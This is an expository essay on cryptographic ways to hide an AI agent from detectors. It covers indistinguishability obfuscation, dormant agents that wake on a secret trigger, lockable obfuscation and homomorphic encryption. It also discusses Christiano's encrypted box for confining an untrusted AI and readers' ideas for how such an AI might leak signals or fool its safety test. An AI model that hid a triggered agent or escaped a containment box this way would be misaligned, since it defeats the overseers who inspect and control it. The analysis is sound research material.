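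Barak and colleagues had already proved a related result that extends to programs with different functions. With enough padding, iO hides an agent whenever any other efficient obfuscator can, provided that obfuscator's output size depends only on the size of its input. Suppose such an obfuscator O′, perhaps a company's secret method, makes a certain agent indistinguishable from a clock. The programmer can instead pad both programs to the size of the output of O′ and apply O. The padded agent has the same size and function as the output of O′ on the agent, so O makes the two indistinguishable, and the same holds for the clock. A detector that could separate the padded agent from the padded clock after obfuscation could therefore defeat O′ if it were run on the result of applying O to the output of O′.

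A best-possible obfuscator can still hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the bits of their input in a fixed order, each at most once. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which can be computed efficiently from any other diagram for that function. An obfuscator can therefore output the smallest diagram, which is the same for all equivalent diagrams and so meets the best-possible standard perfectly. But if the diagram checks a password, anyone can read the password by following the only path that leads to acceptance. Every diagram for that function leaks the password in this way, though a general circuit might still hide it.

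### What would survive if P equalled NP

If P equalled NP, encryption with a key shorter than the message would be impossible, but perfect iO would exist. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that an obfuscator could then efficiently replace any circuit with the smallest equivalent one, choosing the first in dictionary order if several have the same size. The planner and the table have the same smallest equivalent, so the compiler would return the same circuit for both, and even a detector with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which one went in. Barak and colleagues observed that the same method works today without any assumption, but the search takes exponential time.

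iO can therefore work by discarding information instead of locking it away. In the seven-square game, the smallest circuit almost certainly doesn't list 27 sequences of moves, so the planner would be gone. In a game where the smallest circuit does search ahead, the obfuscator would turn a lookup table into a planner. "This program came from an agent" and "this program is an agent" are different statements, and the definition of iO concerns only the first. The candidate constructions do not minimise circuits, so an agent may well still be running inside their output, but nothing in the definition guarantees it.

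Perfect hiding of this kind is probably impossible. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient obfuscator could hide the choice between equivalent programs from observers with unlimited computing power, even just for simple logical formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that this hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes above NP, does not collapse. If they are right, iO for general programs can only be computationally secure, so a detector with enough time could distinguish some obfuscated programs that an efficient one cannot.

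If P equalled NP, iO would also be useless for hiding a dormant agent, one that behaves like a clock until it receives a secret password. A detector could efficiently check whether any input makes the program behave differently from the clock, since that is an NP question, and could find the password. Hiding a dormant agent therefore requires computationally hard problems as well as iO.

### Agents with few triggers

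A dormant agent and a clock differ on at least one input, so the definition of iO doesn't cover them directly. But Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in *On Extractability Obfuscation* that if two programs differ on at most polynomially many inputs, anyone who can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart can also find an input on which the originals differ.

The proof is a binary search. Suppose first that the clock and the dormant agent differ on a single unknown input, and that a detector can tell their obfuscated copies apart with an advantage of 0.12. Consider a hybrid circuit that behaves like the clock on the first half of all inputs and like the agent on the second half. The hybrid is equivalent to the agent if the unknown input is in the second half, and to the clock if it is in the first. By the security of iO, the detector can't distinguish the hybrid from the program it is equivalent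 to, but it can still distinguish it from the other program with an advantage of about 0.12. Running the detector many times on fresh copies therefore shows which half contains the unknown input. Halving the range 128 times in this way locates a 128-bit input exactly.

When the programs differ on several inputs, each step of the search can split the detector's advantage between the two halves, but it also splits the set of differing inputs, so at least one path keeps a measurable advantage. Suppose an agent takes a password and the number of a square, and plays the planner's move if the password is correct, while its harmless twin always returns "stay". They differ on six inputs, the correct password combined with each square except the one with the food. If the detector's advantage is 0.12, at least one of these inputs accounts for 0.02 or more, so some path through the search always stays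 at or above that level, apart from negligible losses. Boyle and colleagues follow every path on which the advantage stays high enough and abandon the others.

The searcher has both original programs, so the agent's source must not contain the password in readable form. If the source stores only a one-way image of the password, such as a hash, a successful detector could be used to invert the hash. If nobody can invert the hash efficiently, no efficient detector can find this agent.

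For an agent that receives 300-bit observations after the password, the number of differing inputs can be close to 2^300. An advantage of 0.12 divided among that many steps would be too small to detect at any of them, and the theorem no longer applies. A standard cryptographic argument covers this case for agents that wait for a random password. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that no efficient procedure can distinguish from truly random bits. The programmer picks a random password s and stores t = G(s) in the program. On each input, the program applies G to the supplied password, runs the planner if the result equals t, and otherwise acts as a clock.

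An efficient detector can't notice if t is replaced with 256 truly random bits, because noticing would break G. G has at most 2^128 possible outputs among 2^256 strings, so with probability at least 1 − 2^−128 no password produces the new t. In that case the planner can never run, and the program has the same function as a clock padded to the same size. By the definition of iO, the detector can't distinguish the two. Together, these two steps show that it can't distinguish the original dormant agent from the clock, however complicated the agent's behaviour is once it wakes. Goyal, Koppula and Waters note in *Lockable Obfuscation* that several earlier iO-based results obfuscate programs of this form, which compute a value and compare its image under a generator with a stored string.

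### Differing-inputs obfuscation

Some triggers don't fit this pattern. For example, an agent might wake whenever it receives a message bearing its programmer's digital signature. There are exponentially many such messages, and the program must contain a working verification key. For cases like this, Barak and colleagues suggested a stronger standard called differing-inputs obfuscation. If it is infeasible to find an input on which two programs differ, it must also be infeasible to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Programs that compute the same function have no differing inputs, so this standard implies iO. A general-purpose obfuscator that met it would hide every dormant agent whose trigger nobody can find by reading the source.

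The later definition that most applications use also gives the observer auxiliary input, which is extra information related to the two programs. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, argues that no obfuscator can meet this definition in general. The paper uses two programs that check a signed message. The first returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise, while the second always returns 0. Finding an input on which they differ requires forging a signature. The auxiliary input is an obfuscated helper program that contains the signing key. The helper takes a program, hashes its text, signs the hash, runs the program on the hash and signature, and returns the single bit that comes out. If the observer gives the helper an obfuscated copy of either program, that bit shows which one it is.

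This is a counterexample only if the helper doesn't also enable forgery. Each use of the helper reveals one bit about the signature on a new message, and Garg and colleagues prove that a caller who can only query it can't learn enough to forge a signature. They conjecture that some obfuscator also protects the helper against someone who reads its code. If the conjecture is true, general-purpose differing-inputs obfuscation is impossible. They favour the conjecture because an attack on it would be easy to check and nobody had found one.

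A later result reduces the dependence on this conjecture. *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* (Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters, 2016) shows that if one-way functions exist that resist even subexponential-time attacks, then differing-inputs obfuscation with the same level of security is impossible for programs that accept inputs of any length. The result doesn't cover programs whose input length has a fixed polynomial bound, or cases where the auxiliary input is shorter than the programs. Garg and colleagues saw no way to extend their own argument to the version without auxiliary input.

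None of this gives a detector a practical way to find the agent that wakes on signed messages, because the helper contains the programmer's signing key, and a programmer who wanted to hide the agent wouldn't publish it. Garg and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to assume a particular program is secure with particular auxiliary input, but each case needs its own argument. The results also don't undermine iO, since their two programs differ on a superpolynomial number of inputs.

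### Lockable obfuscation

One large class of dormant agents can be hidden without iO or differing-inputs obfuscation. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues and, independently, Wichs and Zirdelis (*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*) constructed obfuscators for programs that contain a function f, a lock value y and a message z. On input x, such a program computes f(x), returns z if the result equals y and rejects otherwise. The security proofs for both constructions assume only that it is hard to solve systems of linear equations that contain small random errors, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Cryptographers have studied this problem far more than the assumptions behind iO.

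The guarantee is close to virtual black-box security. If y is random and independent of f and z, an efficient simulator given only the sizes of f and z can produce a fake program that no efficient detector can distinguish from the real one. The obfuscated program therefore hides both the message and the condition it tests for. Wichs and Zirdelis also allow y to come from other distributions, as long as it remains sufficiently unpredictable to someone who knows f and z.

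The digital locker in the previous section opened only when someone typed the password itself, but a lockable program can compute its trigger from ordinary observations. For example, f might scan a camera image for a printed code, and z might be the planner's source code. A programmer could attach this component to a working clock. A detector would find the lockable component but couldn't determine whether it held an agent or was a fake that never opens.

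An everyday event can't serve as the lock. If f reports whether it is raining, y has only two possible values, and the detector can find the message by trying both. Wichs and Zirdelis call programs with an unpredictable lock evasive, because they almost certainly reject any input chosen in advance. Anyone the agent is hidden from will therefore almost certainly never see it activate, unless someone who knows more about y supplies the right input. Once the lock opens, a lockable program releases z in plain form, so anyone watching can read the planner's source, while the version based on iO keeps running the planner in obfuscated form.

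Lockable obfuscation also helps hide agents that never affect the output. Both groups combine it with witness encryption to obtain a restricted form of iO, which hides the choice between two programs if both reject every input. A program that runs the planner internally and always returns 0 would then be indistinguishable from an equally large program that only returns 0. Wichs and Zirdelis left open whether this restricted form can be extended to full iO.

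To handle an arbitrary f, Wichs and Zirdelis first encrypt it with fully homomorphic encryption, so anyone can run it on an input without learning what it computes. The result is also encrypted, so they only need to obfuscate a small program that holds the secret key and tests whether the result decrypts to y.

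## Can any efficient procedure detect an agent running under homomorphic encryption?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone run a program without learning what it computes, because the program, its memory and its outputs all stay encrypted. Wichs and Zirdelis used it for one component of an obfuscated program, but a programmer can also encrypt a whole agent with it. FHE can make the agent look like any program of the same length, including a clock, whereas indistinguishability obfuscation can disguise it only as another program with the same behaviour. But with FHE, nobody can read what the agent does without the secret key.

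### The four algorithms

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested this kind of encryption in 1978 but couldn't find a secure scheme. Craig Gentry published the first one in 2009. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes an FHE scheme as four efficient algorithms:

- KeyGen(λ) returns a public key pk, which anyone may have, and a secret key sk.
- Encrypt(pk, m) returns a ciphertext, which is an encrypted version of the message m.
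- Decrypt(sk, c) returns the message in the ciphertext c.
- Evaluate(pk, f, c₁, …, cₜ) takes a function f and encryptions of m₁, …, mₜ, and returns an encryption of f(m₁, …, mₜ).

Evaluate doesn't use the secret key, so anyone can compute on the encrypted data. A useless version of Evaluate could attach a description of f to the ciphertexts and leave Decrypt to compute f. Gentry rules this out by requiring the result to be as short, and as quick to decrypt, as a fresh ciphertext, however complicated f is. Evaluate's running time may grow only in proportion to the number of gates in f, times a fixed polynomial in λ.

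The security standard is semantic security. An attacker who has the public key chooses two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them, picked by a fair coin toss. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker can guess which message was encrypted with probability more than negligibly above one half. The definition doesn't need to include Evaluate, because an attacker with the public key can already run it.

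Encrypt must use fresh random numbers each time. If it always produced the same ciphertext for the same message, a detector could encrypt the planner's source code and compare the result with the ciphertext under investigation.

### A scheme with small numbers

In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (2010), van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues built a scheme from ordinary arithmetic. In its simplest form, the secret key is an odd number p. The key holder encrypts a bit by adding a small random number, called the noise, to a random multiple of p. The noise is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of p, which is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0.

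Let p = 1,001. An encryption of 1 with noise 5 and an encryption of 0 with noise 6 might be

37 × 1,001 + 5 = 37,042 and 52 × 1,001 + 6 = 52,058.

Someone who doesn't know p can add these ciphertexts to get 89,100, which equals 89 × 1,001 + 11. Since 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, which is 1 XOR 0. Multiplying them gives 1,928,332,436, which is 30 more than a multiple of 1,001. Since 30 is even, the product decrypts to 0, which is 1 AND 0. XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any circuit.

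Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. Once the noise exceeds half of p, about 500 here, the nearest multiple of p is the wrong one. For example, multiplying four encryptions of 1, each with noise 5, gives a ciphertext with noise 625. That ciphertext is 625 above the correct multiple of 1,001 but only 376 below the next one. Because 376 is even, it decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

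Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a key of λ² bits and a random multiplier of λ⁵ bits. At λ = 128, the product of about 127 fresh ciphertexts still decrypts correctly, but each encrypted bit takes up more than four gigabytes. Later schemes produce far smaller ciphertexts.

The noise also makes the scheme secure. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 37,037 and 52,052, and Euclid's algorithm would immediately find their greatest common divisor, 1,001. For the actual ciphertexts, the same algorithm returns 2. Van Dijk and colleagues reduce the scheme's security to the problem of finding a hidden number from a list of its near-multiples. In the public-key version, the public key is a list of encryptions of 0, and anyone can encrypt a bit by adding it to the sum of a random selection from the list.

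### Bootstrapping

An agent may need billions of operations in a row, so something has to reduce the noise along the way. Decryption removes noise, and because it is a computation, anyone can carry it out under encryption. Gentry calls a scheme bootstrappable if it can evaluate its own decryption circuit plus one more gate.

Suppose a ciphertext c encrypts a bit m under one key pair, (pk₁, sk₁), and its noise is close to the limit. The programmer has published the bits of sk₁ encrypted under a second public key, pk₂. The person running the program encrypts the bits of c under pk₂ as well, then applies Evaluate to the decryption circuit. Since that circuit takes sk₁ and c and returns m, evaluating it on their encryptions returns an encryption of m under pk₂. The noise in this new ciphertext depends only on the decryption circuit. Repeating this after every gate allows computations of any length.

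The integer scheme falls just short of this, because decryption divides c by p, and arithmetic on such long numbers creates too much noise. In Gentry's modified version, the public key also contains a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to almost exactly 1/p. The person encrypting a message does the long multiplications in advance, so decryption only has to add up a few numbers. Security then also depends on nobody being able to find which numbers on the list belong to the sum.

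A chain of keys needs one link for each level of the circuit, so the programmer has to decide in advance how long the agent can run. The programmer can avoid this limit by encrypting a secret key under its own public key, but must then also assume circular security, meaning that publishing such a ciphertext is safe. Gentry notes that no attack based on this is known for most schemes, but that its safety is usually hard to prove.

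### Running a whole agent

Evaluate hides data, but a program is also data to the interpreter that runs it. Let U be a universal circuit, meaning a fixed public circuit that can carry out one step of any program up to a certain size. It takes a program P, the contents s of its memory and an observation x, and returns the new contents s′ and an output a. The programmer encrypts the agent's program and initial memory bit by bit. Writing E(·) for an encryption, the person running it then computes

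(E(s′), E(a)) = Evaluate(pk, U, E(P), E(s), E(x))

and repeats this with the new memory for as many steps as required.

In the seven-square game, the runner can encrypt the observation "square 1" with the public key. The planner's move comes out as two ciphertexts, one for each bit, and the runner can't tell whether it is left, right or stay. The programmer could also include the row of squares and the food in P. The planner would then move in an encrypted world and need no outside observations.

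An ordinary computer reads only the parts of its memory that it needs, but Evaluate has to process all of the memory at every step. Gentry points out that if it skipped half the ciphertexts, the runner would learn that they were irrelevant. The length of the output is also fixed in advance. If P halts early, U keeps producing new encryptions of the same final state until the runner stops the run.

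### Why a successful detector would break the encryption

Let A be an agent's program and C a clock's program, padded so that they and their memories have the same lengths. Suppose a detector D receives the public key and a complete record of a run of T steps, including every intermediate ciphertext. Anyone with such a detector could attack the encryption as follows:

1. Submit C and A as the two messages in the semantic-security game.
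2. Receive an encryption of one of them, without knowing which.
3. Use Evaluate to run it for T steps, recording everything.
4. Give the record to D and guess A if D answers "agent", and C otherwise.

The record in step 3 is the same one D would receive in a real run. If D outputs "agent" noticeably more often for agents than for clocks, this attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. The attack takes as long as running D plus T evaluations of U, so it is efficient whenever D is efficient and T is polynomial. If the scheme is semantically secure, no such efficient attack exists, so the advantage of any efficient D must be negligible.

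The integer scheme encrypts single bits, so we still need to connect its security to that of whole programs. Suppose we change the clock's program and memory into the agent's one bit at a time. If the program and memory contain a million bits in total and the detector's total advantage is 0.12, then at least one change must account for an advantage of at least 0.12/1,000,000, or about one in eight million. Because the number of bits is polynomial in λ, a detector with a non-negligible advantage on programs would also have a non-negligible advantage on single bits.

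Anyone with the first ciphertext, which encrypts the program, and the public key can compute the rest of the run, so watching the run gives a detector no extra information. Any detector that uses the full record can be replaced by a somewhat slower one that computes the record itself from the first ciphertext. Measuring the computer's heat or timing doesn't help either, as long as the computer has only the ciphertexts and public information.

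In a discussion of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), an essay on whether an encrypted computation could be conscious, one commenter noted that an observer without the key can't tell when a simulated brain is in a similar state at two different times. Likewise, if the planner returns to the same square with the same memory, its ciphertexts look unrelated to the earlier ones. Gentry gives a similar example of a server that returns three encrypted files from its own storage without knowing which files they are.

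The proof uses only the lengths of A and C, so it applies even to an agent that no non-agent of feasible size can imitate, such as the previous section's hypothetical chess program, which iO couldn't hide. A and C also can't depend on the secret key, because the attacker must write them down without knowing the key. Hiding an agent that has its own decryption key in memory therefore requires an assumption like circular security.

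### What remains visible

The runner can see the number of ciphertexts, which gives an upper limit on the size of the program and its memory. The runner can also see the number of steps, the universal circuit and any unencrypted observations. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example interpreter. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that follow simple rules and can perform any computation. The runner learns that the computation is a Game of Life and how many steps to run it for, but not the pattern on the grid.

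Size can rule out some agents, since a 40-bit program is too short to be a chess engine, but it can't confirm that an agent is present, because a programmer can pad a clock to any length. The decision to use FHE may be stronger evidence. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that FHE requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the resources of ordinary computation, and few people would use that much to hide a clock. But this evidence comes from what the observer knows about people, not from the ciphertexts. If 30% of encrypted runs of a certain size and length contain agents, no efficient examination of one of these runs can noticeably change the 30% probability that it contains one.

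The runner can even compute the right answer without being able to read it. Suppose someone has a reliable code-based detector for ordinary programs and writes it as a circuit F. Then

Evaluate(pk, F, E(P))

is an encryption of F(P), the detector's verdict on the hidden program. A commenter on the essay about encrypted consciousness suggested that an observer could encrypt a copy of themselves under the same key and examine the hidden mind from inside. The copy could see everything, but its findings would also remain encrypted. In both cases the obstacle is the lack of a key to decrypt the answer.

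### When the key is absent

If nobody has the secret key, the agent's moves remain encrypted and it can't steer anything outside the encryption. If someone connects a motor directly to the bits of the output ciphertext, the motor will move, but its movements can't differ detectably between an encrypted agent and an encrypted clock, because the motor would then be a detector. The agent can pursue goals in a simulated world that is encrypted with it, but its choices have no efficiently detectable effect on anything else.

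*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* describes a thought experiment in which the key is moved a light-year away and then destroyed. Neither event changes the computation. Until the key is destroyed, though, its owner could decrypt the agent's moves and carry them out. Other people could then study the agent's behaviour, but its code would remain hidden.

If the key owner will decrypt even one ciphertext for a detector, the detector can submit the encrypted verdict F(P) and read the answer. The definition of semantic security used here doesn't cover detectors that can have ciphertexts decrypted.

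### When the program contains the key

An agent that acts openly without a person's help needs a way to decrypt its own moves. The simplest method is to store the secret key in the program, next to the encrypted agent. An inspector who finds the key can decrypt the agent's source code and examine it like any other program.

If the programmer stores the key in one piece, the inspector can find it easily. A program of a billion bits has fewer than a billion places where a key of known length could start. The inspector can test each candidate by encrypting a few random bits with the public key and checking whether the candidate decrypts them correctly.

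A programmer can scatter the key or have the program reconstruct it, but the program must still decrypt the agent's moves. An inspector who traces a readable move back to its ciphertext can find the decryption routine, run it on the encrypted source code, and read the agent's program. FHE then offers little more protection than ordinary scrambling.

### When the decryption step is obfuscated

Even if the programmer obfuscates the decryption routine so that nobody can extract the key, the inspector can still use the routine. If it decrypts whatever arrives in the two-bit slot for moves, the inspector can put the encrypted verdict there.

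The routine therefore has to reject every ciphertext except the result of running U on the encrypted agent. It could require a proof that the runner evaluated every gate correctly. The obfuscator would then have to protect both the key and this check. Wichs and Zirdelis only had to obfuscate a test for an unpredictable lock, but an agent that acts continually needs a much more general obfuscator.

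Such a package takes readable observations and returns readable moves, so it is an ordinary obfuscated program. The limits on perfect obfuscation and iO from the previous two sections therefore apply to it.

### Christiano's encrypted box

The proof that nobody can detect an encrypted agent also shows that the agent can't detectably affect anything outside the encryption. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed using this to confine a dangerous AI. His proposal assumes that an operator has the source code of a powerful AI that can't be trusted and an automatic test that recognises safe AIs. The operator encrypts the untrusted AI and has it design a safe successor while encrypted. After a fixed time, the operator destroys the AI, applies the test to its encrypted output, and decrypts only the one-bit result. If the successor passes, the operator runs it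 under encryption and decrypts only its output.

One reader objected that Barak and colleagues had proved this impossible, and that Gentry's scheme could encrypt only a program's inputs, not the program itself. Christiano replied that a program is an input to its interpreter. Obfuscation differs from homomorphic encryption in that it gives the person running the program its actual outputs rather than encrypted ones.

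Under FHE, an attacker can still run the encrypted tester from the impossibility proof on the encrypted lock. This gives an encryption of 1, whereas a blank in place of the lock would almost always give an encryption of 0. The attacker can't tell the two encryptions apart, so the attack that defeats every perfect obfuscator fails against FHE.

Another reader asked whether an AI that knew the public key could search for outputs whose ciphertexts would carry a readable message. Christiano answered that encryption uses random numbers, and an AI without them can't predict its ciphertexts. A later commenter suggested that the AI could signal in Morse code by alternating pauses with long computations. A reply pointed out that an encrypted program can't pause, since the runner performs the same operations whatever the AI is thinking.

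The computer that handles the secret key is more vulnerable, because its electrical emissions could leak the key. Christiano suggested destroying the original key and keeping a restricted one that can decrypt only approved outputs, which would also stop a curious operator from reading the rest. Such a key would have to do much the same job as the obfuscated decryption routine described above. He thought this was probably impossible with ordinary computers but might be possible with quantum ones.

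Many replies criticised the safety test instead of the encryption. Several readers doubted that anyone could write a test that a hostile superintelligence couldn't fool, and Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point. If the test had even one flaw, the AI could look for a dangerous program that passed it.

The slowdown from encryption is another obstacle. In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower than normal, and hoped that further research could reduce this to a factor of about 100. *FHE Can't Save Us* accepts the theory behind the box but argues that the slowdown makes it impractical for advanced AI. Its formula doubles the computation required with each additional layer of gates, which is too pessimistic for most circuits. In Gentry's definition the computation is proportional to the number of gates, and a deep circuit doesn't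 need exponentially many. Even a constant slowdown of 1,000 times would be a serious obstacle to training or running a large model.

In a later comment, someone who appears to be Christiano still considers the cryptography sound but no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting. The commenter adds that iO would now be the more natural tool, though probably even slower.

### Whether the ciphertext contains a definite program

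With correct public-key encryption, there is a fact about whether an encrypted agent or an encrypted clock is running, even if no efficient observer can tell which. Suppose encrypting either the agent A or the clock C under a public key pk could produce the same ciphertext c. The matching secret key sk must decrypt every properly made ciphertext to its original message, so Decrypt(sk, c) would have to equal both A and C. Decrypt returns only one answer, so A and C would have to be the same program.

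The argument requires only that a matching secret key exists mathematically, so destroying every copy of the key doesn't change the plaintext. Someone with unlimited time could find the plaintext by encrypting every possible message with every choice of random numbers until one result matched c. If each encrypted bit uses 256 random bits, the search takes up to 2^257 trials per bit. In practical schemes that occasionally decrypt incorrectly, the plaintext is unique except in rare cases.

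The toy scheme shows why the public key matters. With p = 1,001, the ciphertext 37,042 decrypts to 1. With p = 1,029, it decrypts to 0, because 37,042 is 2 less than 36 × 1,029. On its own, this ciphertext could encrypt either bit. But 52,058, the other ciphertext from the example, is 421 from the nearest multiple of 1,029, which is far too much noise for a fresh ciphertext. A public key supplies many more near-multiples of the true p, and in a correct scheme, no two secret keys that fit them all can decrypt a ciphertext differently.

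A one-time pad, by contrast, encrypts a message by XORing it with a random key of the same length, so the ciphertext alone doesn't determine the message. Suppose the ciphertext is 0110. If the key was 1101, the message was 1011, and if the key was 0100, the message was 0010. Every four-bit message fits some key, and all keys are equally likely. Similarly, one key would decrypt a million-bit ciphertext to the planner and another would decrypt it to a clock. If nobody has a record of the key, even unlimited computing power can't recover which program the sender encrypted.

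A one-time pad can't replace FHE, however, because it doesn't allow a single party to run the hidden program. XORing two encrypted bits works, since it XORs both the messages and their keys. Multiplying them gives

(m₁ + k₁)(m₂ + k₂) = m₁m₂ + m₁k₂ + m₂k₁ + k₁k₂,

where the terms that hide m₁m₂ depend on the messages themselves, so no key chosen in advance will remove them.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* gets around this by dividing the computation among at least three parties, a technique called secure multi-party computation. Each secret becomes the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The parties can add and multiply their secrets by working with the points and exchanging messages, so together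 they can run any program. In a test, the Game of Life ran only about three times slower this way than without encryption.

This protects the program from each party separately, but any two of the three can combine their points and recover it, so a detector that can inspect all the computers would easily find the agent. FHE gives a weaker guarantee against each party because it relies on an unproven assumption, but it still hides the agent from an efficient detector that can see the whole machine.

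The observer may be unable to establish that FHE ciphertexts contain any program at all. In many schemes based on LWE, no efficient procedure can distinguish a genuine public key from a random string, and a "ciphertext" made with a random string in place of a genuine key contains almost no information about the message. Security proofs for these schemes use these facts. Whether a given public key is genuine still has a definite mathematical answer, which an observer with unlimited time could find.

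The essay on encrypted consciousness argues that a computer's physical state determines which mind it contains, but that no efficient procedure can identify that mind if it is encrypted and the key is gone. The essay concludes that the mind in some sense exceeds physics. A commenter replied that the physical state still determines everything, and that only efficient reconstruction from outside fails. This more modest conclusion is enough for agent detection. The genuine public key and the first ciphertext determine which program is running, even if no efficient detector can identify it. This holds whether or not a value-learning system should take the hidden agent into account.

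## Do these schemes exist, and could they be broken?

Programmers can already download FHE software, and researchers have built obfuscators for very small programs. All these schemes are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, which no one has proven. Lockable obfuscation, which hides dormant agents, needs only learning with errors (LWE) to be hard. FHE usually relies on LWE too, and also needs circular security if the agent is to run indefinitely. The best-supported constructions of iO, which can hide an active agent, depend on the hardness of several other problems, one of which a large quantum computer could solve. In late 2026 AI systems found new attacks on some of the mathematics behind cryptography, and the companies that own those systems have kept some of the findings secret.

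### The first iO candidate

Garg, Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate for general-purpose iO in 2013. Their obfuscator turns a circuit into a long sequence of steps, each with two matrices (tables of numbers), one for an input bit of 0 and one for 1. To run the program, a user picks the matrix for the input bit at each step, multiplies the chosen matrices and reads the output from the product. The obfuscator scrambles the matrices so that partial products are meaningless, then encodes every entry with a multilinear map. Such a map hides numbers but lets anyone add them, multiply them a fixed number of times, and check whether the final result is zero.

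Whenever the zero check reports a zero, it also leaks a number that depends on the map's secrets, and an attacker can combine many such numbers. In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry used this leak against several descendants of the 2013 scheme to tell apart obfuscated versions of equivalent programs in polynomial time. A year later Chen, Gentry and Halevi did the same for the original scheme on programs of a certain form. For programs of that form, the original scheme can't be relied on to hide a planner behind a lookup table.

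Cryptographers repaired some of these schemes but couldn't prove that breaking them was as hard as solving a simple, well-studied problem, so they looked for constructions that multiply hidden numbers fewer times. An older tool, the pairing, allows exactly one multiplication, and cryptographers had used it since about 2000 without finding comparable attacks.

### iO from pairings

Pairings work on elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them. To hide a number a, one publishes aP, the sum of a copies of a public point P. Recovering a from aP is the discrete logarithm problem, which no published method solves efficiently on an ordinary computer. A pairing takes aP and bP and returns an encoding of the product ab. This encoding is in a different group, so the pairing can't multiply it again.

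In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from four assumptions:

- Pairings: even with a suitable pairing available, nobody can efficiently distinguish encodings of a, b and ab from encodings of a, b and an unrelated random number, as long as all three are in the same group.
- LWE: nobody can efficiently solve linear equations that all contain small random errors.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields: nobody can efficiently solve linear equations, modulo a large prime, when most are exact but a few random ones contain arbitrary errors.
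- Local pseudorandom generators: some generator stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for a constant τ above zero, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

The construction has to run such a generator on a hidden seed, which takes more than the one multiplication a pairing allows. Jain, Lin and Sahai publish the seed in a disguised form that LPN protects. Anyone can compute on the disguised seed, but the LPN errors make a few of the outputs wrong. The list of corrections is therefore mostly zeros, so the obfuscator can compress it into small matrices whose products restore the full list. A pairing can multiply these matrices while their entries stay hidden.

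Their second construction, published in 2022, doesn't need LWE and uses a similar pairing assumption. In 2024 Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the local generator with another variant of LPN. Cryptographers had studied most of these problems for years before anyone used them for iO, so the evidence that they are hard is much better than it was for multilinear maps.

The proofs require subexponential hardness, meaning that for some constant ε above zero, even an attacker who takes 2^(n^ε) steps must fail. They need this to offset the security loss, which is exponential in the length of the program's input. For a program with 300-bit inputs and a target of 128-bit security, n^ε has to be at least about 428. If ε is 1/2, n must be about 183,000.

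### Why quantum computers break pairings

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Given P and aP, anyone can compute the function

f(x, y) = xP + y(aP) = (x + ya)P.

The value of f(x, y) stays the same if x increases by a and y decreases by 1. A quantum computer can evaluate f on a superposition of many inputs, then apply a Fourier transform to detect this repeating pattern and recover a.

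A quantum detector running this algorithm could read the numbers that the pairing is supposed to hide, so the security proofs for these iO constructions would no longer apply. Quantum computers large enough for this don't exist yet, but an inspector can keep a copy of an obfuscated program until they do.

### iO from lattices

Several groups have tried to use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to build iO that resists quantum computers. A common approach is to encrypt the program with FHE and publish a hint that decrypts only its final output. This would supply the restricted decryption key that an encrypted agent needs to act openly. But the hint can leak information about the noise in the ciphertexts, so the designers have to assume that LWE stays hard for someone who has the hint.

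Such assumptions have a poor record. In 2021 Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to two of them, one proposed by Gay and Pass and the other by Wee and Wichs. The assumptions didn't specify how to write certain circuits, and for some choices the hints leaked enough to tell supposedly indistinguishable distributions apart. The obfuscators remained unbroken because they didn't have to use those circuits.

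Three proposals followed in 2025, all relying on new assumptions. Hsieh, Jain and Lin designed hints that look random and reveal nothing obvious about the noise. Cini, Lai and Woo drew theirs from a public probability distribution, requiring only that they decrypt correctly. Diamond iO, by Suegami and Bottazzi, also relies on evasive LWE, roughly the assumption that certain hints are harmless if the values they let an attacker compute look random.

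Also in 2025, Döttling, Jain and colleagues gave a simple counterexample to every known version of evasive LWE in which some of the random choices behind the hints stay secret. Hsieh, Jain and Lin found other counterexamples. A counterexample to a general assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes that rely on it, but it removes the evidence that their security proofs provided. Cryptographers still have no iO construction that both resists quantum computers and rests on well-studied assumptions.

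### Learning with errors and circular security

An LWE problem hides a list of numbers s behind equations with small errors. Let s = (12, 35), and compute modulo 97. The exact equation for the coefficients (5, 8) is

5 × 12 + 8 × 35 = 340 = 49 (mod 97).

The problem might give 50 instead of 49 and, for the coefficients (20, 3), 52 instead of 54. Without these errors, two such equations would be enough to find s by elimination, the method taught in school. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination combines so many equations that the accumulated errors hide the answer.

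Oded Regev proved in 2005 that anyone who can solve random LWE problems can use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain approximation problems on lattices. LWE therefore has the kind of link between worst-case and average-case hardness that nobody has found for NP in general. The link doesn't prove that LWE is hard, because the lattice problems might be easy.

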